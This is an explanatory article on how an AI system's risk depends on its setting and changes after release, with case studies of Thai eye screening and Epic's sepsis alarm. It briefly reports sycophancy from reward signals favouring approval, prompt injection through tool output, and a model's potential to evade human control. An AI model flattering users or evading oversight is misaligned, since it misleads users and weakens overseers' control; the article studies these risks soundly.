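# Risks that AI developers miss in particular settings, and how risk changes after a system is released

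## What makes the risk of an AI system depend on where and when it is used?

The risk of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the probability that it causes harm, combined with how severe the harm would be. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines risk this way, as does the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts. Probability and severity depend on how the system is used as well as on the software. The probability depends on who uses the system, for what, and whether anyone checks the result, while the severity depends on what people do with the output. Both can also change after release, sometimes without any change to the system itself.

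The problem affects two broad kinds of AI. A predictive model turns a record into a score. For example, a hospital's model might use a patient's age, blood tests and diagnoses to estimate the chance of readmission within a month. A language model takes in text and writes text. Developers increasingly connect language models to tools, such as a web browser or a file system, so that the models can carry out tasks with little supervision. They call the resulting system an agent.

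### Models, systems and the organisations behind them

A model is the trained network or formula that turns inputs into outputs. Training a neural network produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed until someone trains the network again. A system is the model plus everything around it when people use it: its tools, memory and interface, the standing instructions that precede every conversation (the system prompt), and the filters that block some inputs or outputs. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

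Systems built on the same model can carry quite different risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of a new release, covers two products with identical weights. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Testing the model alone can therefore overstate or understate a product's risk, depending on what the product adds.

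The developer is the organisation that trains the model or builds the system. These may be two different companies, since many firms build products on a model that they rent from another. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a bank. (The European Commission's text of the AI Act has "provider" where this reference has "developer", and it does not count a private person as a deployer.)

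"Setting" here means the users, task, workflow, institution and surrounding conditions. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) adds incentives and unwritten norms, and illustrates why with a hiring tool that ranks job applicants. The ranking determines which applications a recruiter sees first, and a recruiter short of time may settle for the names near the top. The effect on applicants then depends partly on the recruiter's workload, which no measurement of the model would reveal.

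### One answer in three settings

A chatbot might tend to reply "A little more than it says won't hurt" when someone asks about exceeding a stated amount. If a home cook asks about the chilli in a stew, the worst outcome is a bad dinner. If a pharmacy assistant asks about a liquid painkiller for a two-year-old, the same reply could injure the child, although a pharmacist who checks every dose would probably catch the mistake. If a person in acute distress asks about sleeping tablets while alone at night, that person could die, and nobody else is there to check the answer.

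The words on the screen are the same each time. What differs is the two factors of the risk:

$$\text{risk}(\text{output}, \text{setting}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{output}, \text{setting}) \times \text{severity}(\text{harm}, \text{setting})$$

The output alone is not enough to work out either factor. If the pharmacist is too busy to check doses on a Saturday, the first factor rises even though the chatbot has not changed. A context-specific risk is a risk of harm that arises only or mainly in a particular setting. The pharmacy has a deployer, an organisation that knows its own procedures and could spot the danger. In the kitchen and bedroom examples, the developer is the only organisation involved, and it does not see the setting.

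In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the safety of an answer depends on who is asking. They put health and money questions, modelled on Reddit posts, to three leading language models. Another language model then rated every answer for safety from 1 to 7, first without information about the user and then with a profile written by health care or finance professionals. For the most vulnerable profiles, ratings of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For the least vulnerable, the answers scored 5 or 6, so the rating without a profile was, if anything, a little strict for those users.

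*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) repeated the exercise with real users instead of imaginary ones, drawing on the complete chat histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Earlier chats were enough to build a user profile for 5,657 health conversations. About a quarter of the conversations that the judge rated low-risk without the profile became high-risk with it. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, by 26 to 30 percentage points, which makes sense because fasting or heavy lifting is harmless for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery. Changes from high-risk to low-risk were much rarer.

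The exact sizes deserve some caution because both studies used a language model as judge and neither observed anyone coming to harm. The second study also borrowed its scoring rules from the first, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. But the direction of the results fits a much older view in safety engineering. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson for the argument that a claim about the safety of software means nothing without the context in which the software runs. Participants at a US workshop reached much the same position, and the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance.

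Leveson's principle has limits, because some dangers, such as a model's ability to help an attacker break into computers, vary little from one ordinary user to the next. Developers can learn a good deal about these dangers in their own laboratories. Kempermann and colleagues call them universal risks and distinguish them from harms that depend on a person's circumstances.

### From training to release

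A language model first learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data, in a stage called pre-training. Post-training then makes it useful. Developers show the model examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then apply reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second step. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-rated ones more likely and responses like the low-rated ones less likely.

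The score is the reward signal. Developers usually combine several, and OpenAI lists some of its own questions: whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for behaviour, whether users like it. The relative weight of each one matters as much as the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total reward is a weighted sum of correctness and user approval:

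$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{correctness} + w_2 \cdot \text{approval}$$

Answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, while answer B scores 0.6 for correctness and 0.9 for approval. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, A totals 0.82 and B totals 0.66, so training favours A. If the weights are equal, A totals 0.70 and B totals 0.75, so training favours B. A developer can therefore reverse which answer the model learns to prefer by changing only the weights.

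Developers test a system before release, and they call these tests evaluations. In 2025 OpenAI described running large sets of test questions, having experienced staff talk with the new model, checking its safety, and giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions (an A/B test). The safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though the company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Anthropic's card for its September 2026 release reports evaluations in seven areas, including cybersecurity, the safety of agents and the model's general alignment with its intended values. Most of the results come from the final checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights that a developer can test, release or restore. The usual test for a predictive model is simpler. The developer holds back some of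 the records, runs the finished model on them and counts how often its predictions match what happened.

Development usually continues after a system is released to users or deployers. Bengio and colleagues describe a last stage in which developers gather feedback, monitor the system's performance and keep updating it, often with further training. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

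### What can change after release

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) draws a contrast with aviation. Engineers freeze aircraft software once it has its certificate, whereas AI systems go on changing through retraining, new data and wider access to tools. A little notation helps to keep the changes apart. Write the output of a system as

$$y = f_\theta(x, c)$$

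where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for what the user or the outside world supplies, and $c$ for the rest of what the model takes in, such as the system prompt, the conversation so far, stored memories and the results of tools. Each of the three can change, and the output $y$ can find its way back into any of them.

The first and most obvious change is in the world that supplies $x$. A hospital's risk score can become inaccurate because a new treatment has changed which patients recover. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to the correct answer. Both can happen without any change to the model. People also find new uses for a system they already have. In May 2025, OpenAI said that users had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it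 had seen much less of a year earlier.

The term $c$ tends to grow. An assistant might save a note that a cook dislikes warnings, and months later it might omit a warning from an answer about medicine because of that note. *Context Scaling* (2026) lists several such problems that can build up while $\theta$ stays fixed: errors in stored summaries that spread to later sessions, hostile instructions that enter through a tool's output, and gradual shifts in what the system refuses or how readily it defers to the user. People also deliberately edit $c$ and the software around the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists changes to prompts, filters, document search, tools and the rules that route a question to one model or another, any of which can alter behaviour without changing the weights.

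Retraining, meaning any further training that alters a model's weights after its first release, changes $\theta$ itself. A developer might retrain a chatbot to sound friendlier and find that the new version corrects users' mistakes less often. Such updates are frequent. OpenAI released five major ones to GPT-4o in about a year. Outsiders may not notice them, because the product's name often stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall traced one name in the programming interface of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, "deepseek-chat", through ten releases in nineteen months. Some of those were new model versions rather than small adjustments to an old one, but either kind of release can change how a deployer's software behaves overnight if it calls the model by name, even when the deployer has not edited the code.

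The last kind of change comes from the system's own influence on its data. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs affect the data, memory or rewards that shape its later outputs. Lending is the example in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026): if a model decides who gets a loan, later data may include only the people it approved. Should the model wrongly turn down reliable borrowers, no repayment record will ever expose the error. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) states the condition for this sort of loop precisely. It exists only where the decision affects which data enter the next round of training. If the bank could somehow learn how every applicant would have repaid, approved or not, retraining would involve no loop of this sort. (A prediction can also alter the very outcome it predicts, an effect that researchers call performativity.)

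Repeating the release tests would catch some of these changes and miss others. An unchanged model will get the same score on the same questions even if the world around it has changed. A test that starts with an empty memory cannot show how months of stored notes would affect the system. Changes from retraining should be the easiest to catch, because the developer knows when retraining happened and can test the new checkpoint before releasing it, provided the tests cover the behaviour that changed. Feedback loops pose a different problem, because developers normally respond to a changed world by collecting new data, and the system has already influenced that data.

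A bad memory and a bad weight update also need different repairs, because restoring an old checkpoint doesn't remove the memory and deleting the memory doesn't undo a change to the weights. *Context Scaling* therefore recommends keeping separate records for the two kinds of rollback, and writing incident reports that trace a harmful decision to the specific memory, document, tool output or update that preceded it.

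That tracing is hard when several changes act together. Suppose the kitchen chatbot becomes popular and people start asking it about medicines. Its memory still holds notes on which users disliked warnings when they asked about cooking. The developer retrains it on users' ratings, which favour short, reassuring replies, and users who want more caution gradually leave, so their ratings are lost. A review of any one of these changes might find little wrong.

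A harm that appears in use may come from a risk the developer missed at release or from one that arose afterwards, and the date of the harm does not show which. Suppose a person in distress first writes to a chatbot in its sixth month and gets a dangerous reply. The chatbot may have been prone to give that reply since release, in which case better tests beforehand could have found the problem. But if retraining in the fifth month introduced it, no test before release could have found it.

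## Why do developers miss risks that belong to one setting?

Developers usually miss the risks of a particular setting unintentionally, because good practice in computer science involves leaving the setting out, or because nobody who knew the setting was in a position to tell them. Commercial pressure makes both problems worse.

### What abstraction leaves out

Computer science students learn early to treat software as a black box. They define its inputs, its outputs and how the two relate, and then they can ignore everything else. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that this habit, called abstraction, breaks down when the goal is a social one such as fairness, because fairness belongs to a whole court or hiring process and the model is only one part of that. Their reasoning extends to injury and financial loss, which also depend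 on what people do with a model's output. The paper describes five "traps" that abstraction can lead developers into.

The framing trap is to analyse the model without the rest of the process that produces the outcome. Some US courts use a score that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear at a hearing. The developer might guarantee that the score treats racial groups alike, but judges make the decisions, and they do not follow the scores consistently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool recommends detention for 30% of defendants in each of two groups. Judges accept all of those recommendations, but they also detain people the tool would release, 10% of them in the first group and 30% in the second. The court then detains 37% of the first group and 51% of the second, a disparity of 14 percentage points, even though the tool's recommendations have none.

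The portability trap is the mistake of moving a tool from one social setting to another as if nothing important had changed. Programmers value reusable code, and machine learning makes reuse unusually easy because it groups problems by their mathematical form. Predicting who will commit another crime, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all "classification", so one method seems to suit all three. Selbst and colleagues warn that a tool may not even transfer between two courts, since local concerns about fairness differ. Statistical methods for adapting a model to new data offer limited help because they represent the new setting as a change in the distribution of inputs and outcomes, which leaves out much of what matters about a courtroom.

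In an older example, the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had designed for a development project and that failed in West Africa. The engineers had worked to different electrical standards and had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Akrich called such built-in expectations about users a "script". A general-purpose chatbot is an extreme case of portability because its developer intends it for use nearly everywhere and so has no particular script to check.

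The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the people and institutions around it. Before risk scores, a judge heard a probation officer's recommendation and formed a view. A judge who is also given a score might defer to it because it looks rigorous, or might resent a private company's influence over the court, and that reaction may change over years of daily use. The tool can also shift what the institution values. Sentencing has at least seven traditional purposes, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution, but a risk score puts a number on only one, which is confining dangerous people. Because it has a number, that purpose may gradually crowd out the others. A new tool can also affect the balance of power among staff. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who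 could run them and interpret the results. Developers are especially likely to miss ripple effects because they can't observe them before release.

Two further traps concern the system's goal. In the formalism trap, a developer replaces a disputed idea with a formula. For example, ProPublica called the COMPAS risk score unfair because its error rates differed between groups, while its maker, Northpointe, called it fair because its accuracy was equal across groups. No calculation can settle which measure a court should use. In the solutionism trap, a developer starts from the technology and so never asks whether the institution needed a model.

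Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can model a whole society, and that trying to would lose the benefits of abstraction. They suggest a fairly modest remedy: defining the system to include at least one technical element and one social one, such as the score and the judge.

### When a test cannot choose between models

A developer who takes the setting seriously can still be misled by a good test score. Imagine a model that estimates rents from floor area and number of rooms. In the city that supplied the data, every flat happens to have exactly 20 square metres per room. Let $x_1$ be the floor area divided by 20 and $x_2$ the number of rooms, and suppose the correct monthly rent there is 400 euros per room. Then every model of the form

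$$\hat{y} = 400\,[a x_1 + (1-a) x_2]$$

is perfect, whatever the value of $a$, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Held-back records from the same city cannot reveal whether the model uses area ($a=1$) or rooms ($a=0$). Now take the model to a city with smaller rooms. For a flat of 40 square metres with three rooms, the first version estimates 800 euros and the second 1,200.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its name in the field. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-back data. If $R_P(f)$ is the average error of model $f$ on data like the training data, one way to write the set of equally good models is

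$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R_P(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable error and $\varepsilon$ is a difference too small to matter. Training returns one member of this set. Which one may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting weights and other chance elements of training. In a new setting the members of the set can have very different errors, and the usual test gives no reason to prefer any of them.

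To measure the effect, the team trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition model that differed only in the seed. On the ordinary test, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy fell for every copy, as commonly happens with unfamiliar inputs, but the wider spread between copies indicates underspecification. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped, since the team found no clear correlation between that score and accuracy on the damaged images.

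Language models of the time had the same weakness. The team built 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are, and all of them agreed closely with human ratings. But the versions differed in how strongly they linked professions with gender. The correlation between a version's associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. That difference would have mattered to a company using one of these models to sort job applications.

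These models are tiny by current standards, and later work is mixed on whether the problem shrinks with size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked how far the predictions of differently seeded language models drifted apart during training. The larger models' predictions converged again late in training, but the smaller models' never did. That is encouraging, but the measure averages over words, and the models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones. Unusual settings are probably more like the rare words.

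The problem also turns up in post-training. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of a language model fine-tuned twice with different seeds. Both versions were 60% accurate, but their predictions overlapped by only 20%. Many developers use a network called a reward model, instead of human raters, to supply the reward signal. *Helping or Herding* (2023) compared 25 reward models. All had similar accuracy on familiar data, but they disagreed on unfamiliar data, and a language model tuned with one of them picked up that reward model's particular preferences.

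D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check directly for the behaviour that a particular use requires. In the rent example, a single flat with small rooms would be enough to tell the two models apart. But the developer has to know that such flats exist, so stress tests still require knowledge of the setting. With very large models, a developer that can afford only one full training run has a single member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ and cannot see how much the others would have differed.

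### Tests that stop at the model

Most evaluations score a model's answers to questions and seldom include a person who uses those answers. Holmes and colleagues argue that many of the most important effects of AI come from how people adapt to a system, misuse it or rely on it too much, and that standard evaluation treats these effects as noise to remove. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, is meant to test every developer's model under the same conditions. Leaving out the differences between workplaces makes the scores comparable but also removes information that a particular workplace needs.

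Their hiring tool is meant for a publicly owned rail operator with about 1,000 employees, which needs to screen applicants for the job of Rail Operations Controller. The work is critical to safety, recruitment is hurried, and the posts are spread across 20 regions. The tool ranks candidates and has a chatbot that answers questions from staff about them. Its ranking accuracy would be easy to report, but a test that ends when the model produces its ranking cannot show whether staff begin to repeat the chatbot's descriptions in hiring discussions, or stop reading the applications near the bottom of the list.

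This gap can also lead an organisation to misdiagnose a problem. If the operator's new controllers perform badly, managers may blame the model when the cause was a deadline that left no time for proper interviews. Holmes and colleagues propose that, before testing, the organisation write down which outcomes matter to it and how the system could plausibly affect them. It could then measure some of these from the model's outputs alone, and others only by watching people work. The rail operator example shows how much a developer would have to learn about one employer to test for that employer's risks, but it is only an illustration and does not show that the procedure would improve real decisions.

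### What developers cannot see

After release, a developer could in principle learn about settings from the way people use its system. Outsiders can't easily tell how much developers know. The best regular evidence is an index that scores companies on how much they disclose about foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because 55 of the questions were new and the researchers had made others stricter.

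The companies disclosed little about how their models are used. On average, they earned 25% of the points for usage data and 29% of the points for impact, a category that covers which products use the model and who their users are. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Some companies do study usage. Anthropic, for example, published an analysis of a million consumer conversations. But IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses and came first and second in the index, said they lacked key information from deployers about how much customers used their models and for what.

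The index measures how much companies disclose, not how much they know. A company may know a great deal about its users and publish none of it. It can also earn a point for information it lacks, if it admits the gap and names the party that holds the information. Writer received full marks for usage data even though it could not see some of that data. A developer that releases its weights for anyone to download, as five of the 13 did, may see even less, because people can run the model on their own computers.

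It would help if a system noticed that it lacked information about the setting and asked for it, but models that write code often don't. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) uses "underspecification" in a different sense, to describe a request that omits necessary details. The researchers gave models programming tasks with details missing and sampled up to 25 answers to each. On average, the answers were 2.79 times as inconsistent as with the full description. That inconsistency might have served as a warning, but for a large share of the tasks the models settled on one reading and kept to it, so nothing in the answers revealed that another was possible. Programmers can at least run the code to see whether it works, whereas a pharmacy assistant who forgets to mention that a patient is two years old has no such check.

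### Incentives, speed and who is in the room

Developers have to spend money to look for problems, and they can lose more if they find any. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, 12 published capability test results for their main model, but only four had tested its risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability results attract customers, while a published risk could help someone who later sues the company.

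Companies may also miss risks less deliberately, through their everyday routines. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University draws on the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that the routines that make firms efficient can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants them to find. Staff tend to interpret a new duty to fit the work they already do. An AI company might therefore turn a duty to prevent harm into another set of automated tests, because it already employs people who are good at writing them.

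The essay also argues that the expertise needed to prevent a harm often lies outside the companies that build models. A recruiter, a social worker or a former defendant might see at once how a tool would go wrong, but they are seldom present when the developer decides what to test. Selbst and colleagues argue that when researchers choose a definition of fairness, they also choose whose problem to solve, sometimes without noticing, and that they are most likely to hear from groups that already have access to them.

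*Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) describes organisations that reward deploying AI quickly over preparing for it, which leaves their staff without proper training. A developer may assume that trained staff will check the system's output, while the deployer assumes that the developer has already tested for anything serious, so each relies on a check that the other may not make. The article gives no figures on how often this happens, and the claim that speed causes developers to miss risks is based more on plausible reasoning than on measurement.

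### Does safety belong to the model or to the setting?

If so much depends on the setting, perhaps the people who know it should do most of the safety work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (also an author of the transparency index) argued along these lines in March 2024, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. They wrote that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningful only if they specify a context.

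Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be ordinary, such as a note that a project has an urgent deadline and a request to see the attached page. The harm is in the page, which is not shown to the model writing the email. A model could refuse all such requests only by refusing to write emails, which would make it useless to honest people. They therefore think the main defence should be at the point of attack, with tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also think developers are better off not looking too hard for misuses, because a company that found one it could not prevent would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for it.

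The argument has become somewhat weaker as systems have changed. An agent that writes the email and also builds the fake login page has evidence of the attack in its own working record. An attacker can still hide the context by splitting the job between separate sessions, but the context is no longer missing from every request.

The essay is also narrower than its title suggests. It is mainly about deliberate misuse and minor cheating, and says its argument applies less strongly to accidents. It explicitly excludes people who rely too much on a flawed model for legal or medical advice, and says that studying the model makes sense in those cases. Its central premise still fits many ordinary accidents, because a chatbot can lack information about whether it is advising a pharmacy for the same reason it can lack information about whether it is helping a thief.

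Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. The clearest cases for model-level measures are outputs that are harmful whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children, an example Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give. Other dangers follow a model into every setting, and Kempermann and colleagues call these universal risks. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call them "upstream" concerns and include a model's ability to evade human control or to explain how to make a bomb. Traditional safety engineering is "downstream" work, such as examining a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. It would make little sense to ask every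 bank and school that uses a language model to investigate separately whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Wan and colleagues report that several companies have already found they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks enough to release a model.

A second reply is that a deployer may know its setting perfectly and still have no way to examine the model. Only two of the 13 companies in the index published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a customer cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers. Many deployers could do little with this material even if they had it. Holmes and colleagues observe that many organisations adopting AI have no evaluation staff, and Terren contrasts a multinational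 that has lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform that has bought an off-the-shelf tool. Some of the scholars discussed in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay think regulation that relies on the companies themselves is the only realistic kind, because companies have more expertise and resources than governments. Large developers have a similar advantage over small deployers.

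In much consumer use, such as the late-night question about sleeping tablets, there is no deployer to take over the work, so the developer must either act on incomplete information or leave the risk unaddressed. The same essay cites a precedent from the car industry, where manufacturers must allow for the "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even if the contract forbids it. A manufacturer can expect some drivers to speed without knowing each of them.

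Much of the disagreement comes from confusing where someone must look to judge a risk with who can reduce it. For context-specific risks, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about where to look. That does not settle who can reduce the risks, and their own proposals still give developers work to do. They want anyone who hosts a model to monitor its use and report misuse, which is easier than judging single requests because an account may have made hundreds of them. They also think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses. Anthropic, too, works on safety outside the model, by selling the same weights with stricter or looser safeguards.

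Neither the developer nor the operator can manage the risks of a workplace tool alone. The rail operator can find out whether its recruiters have stopped reading applications, and it can change their deadlines or require a second reader, but it cannot retrain the model or choose another of the equally good models. The developer can do both, but it would not know that it needed to unless the operator reported the problem. The operator also needs to hear about changes to the model. All 13 companies in the index published a log of changes, but six did not explain how they number and retire versions, which can leave a customer unsure which version its software is using.

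## What has gone wrong when systems met settings their makers had not tested?

The best-documented failures come from health care, because hospitals record what happens to patients, which lets researchers compare a system's output with the outcome. They involve a system that reads photographs of the eye, an alarm for a dangerous reaction to infection, a score for choosing who gets extra care, and chatbots that give medical advice.

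### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness if nobody finds the damage early. Thailand's health ministry wants to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. But the country has about 4.5 million of them and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses therefore photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to specialists elsewhere, and an answer can take up to ten weeks.

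Google had built a model that could, in principle, read such a photograph in under ten minutes, and it identified signs of disease with more than 90% accuracy. Its researchers put the model into 11 clinics and visited regularly over eight months to observe and interview the nurses. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe a conflict between the picture quality the model required and what clinics with few resources could produce. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any picture below a quality threshold. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures.

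The rejections were a safety measure, because a dark or blurred patch might hide a sign of disease, and a patient wrongly given the all-clear could lose their sight. In a laboratory, a rejected picture only means one fewer to score, but in Thailand the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily leave work. Nurses lost time retaking pictures, and were frustrated when the system rejected a picture that they believed showed a healthy eye. Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system had to upload each picture for processing. One nurse said that people had been waiting since six in the morning, and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

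These problems arose even though the model read Thai patients' eyes about as well as expected from its laboratory results. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients whom Thailand's national programme screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The model's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%, against 93.5% for specialists in the region. Nearly a third of the patients received referrals for disease, poor vision or an ungradable picture, which is many appointments for 200 specialists to handle.

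The first fix was to the procedure around the model. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that eye specialists began to review rejected pictures alongside the patients' medical records, instead of the clinic referring everyone automatically. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey. The team also discussed training nurses to use judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect pictures. HLTH (2024), a health-industry outlet, reported that partners in India and Thailand planned to provide six million free screenings with the model over ten years.

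The field study was small, and Google staff carried it out. It documents travel, frustration and lost time, but does not show that anyone's sight suffered. It also found that nurses who got a positive result on the spot could refer the patient sooner.

### A sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it develops. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted this first version. The model used each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, alerted staff when the score reached six, which was within the range Epic recommended.

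Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If $s^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis and $s^-$ is the score of a randomly chosen patient who does not, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-)$$

Epic had reported AUROC values between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A Michigan team measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported that the team had examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

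Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Its AUROC of 0.63 is not the share of cases it caught. The model also raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. In every 1,000 stays, staff would have received alerts about nearly 200 patients, of whom a little over 20 had sepsis, and the model would have missed more than 40 others who had it.

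Epic disputed the study. The two sides' figures differ partly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified it from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the US government's health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the disagreement was about the definition. But a hospital wants a warning before its doctors recognise sepsis, and a model that learns to predict doctors' actions may not provide one.

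In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated the sepsis model's performance three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, each time discarding more of its later scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
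| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUROC is slightly worse than chance. A likely reason is that the first version used antibiotics as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the doctor learns nothing new from the alert. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered some relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Some of the fall may also be because any model has less data early in a stay. Either way, the model gave staff little warning that they could use.

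Results at other hospitals varied widely. Published AUROCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that at two county emergency departments the model caught 14.7% of cases within six hours, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Staff who get frequent false alarms may also learn to ignore the true ones. At one major health system, staff acknowledged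 only 13% of the alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026).

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tracked its performance over 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran silently on the same patients.

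It still behaved quite differently from one site to another. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan would have to send an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at a score of 37. If Michigan borrowed Emory's threshold, it would miss many more patients. How often an alert is right also depends on how common sepsis is among the local patients. If $\pi$ is the share of patients who develop it, the proportion of correct alerts is

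$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\pi)}$$

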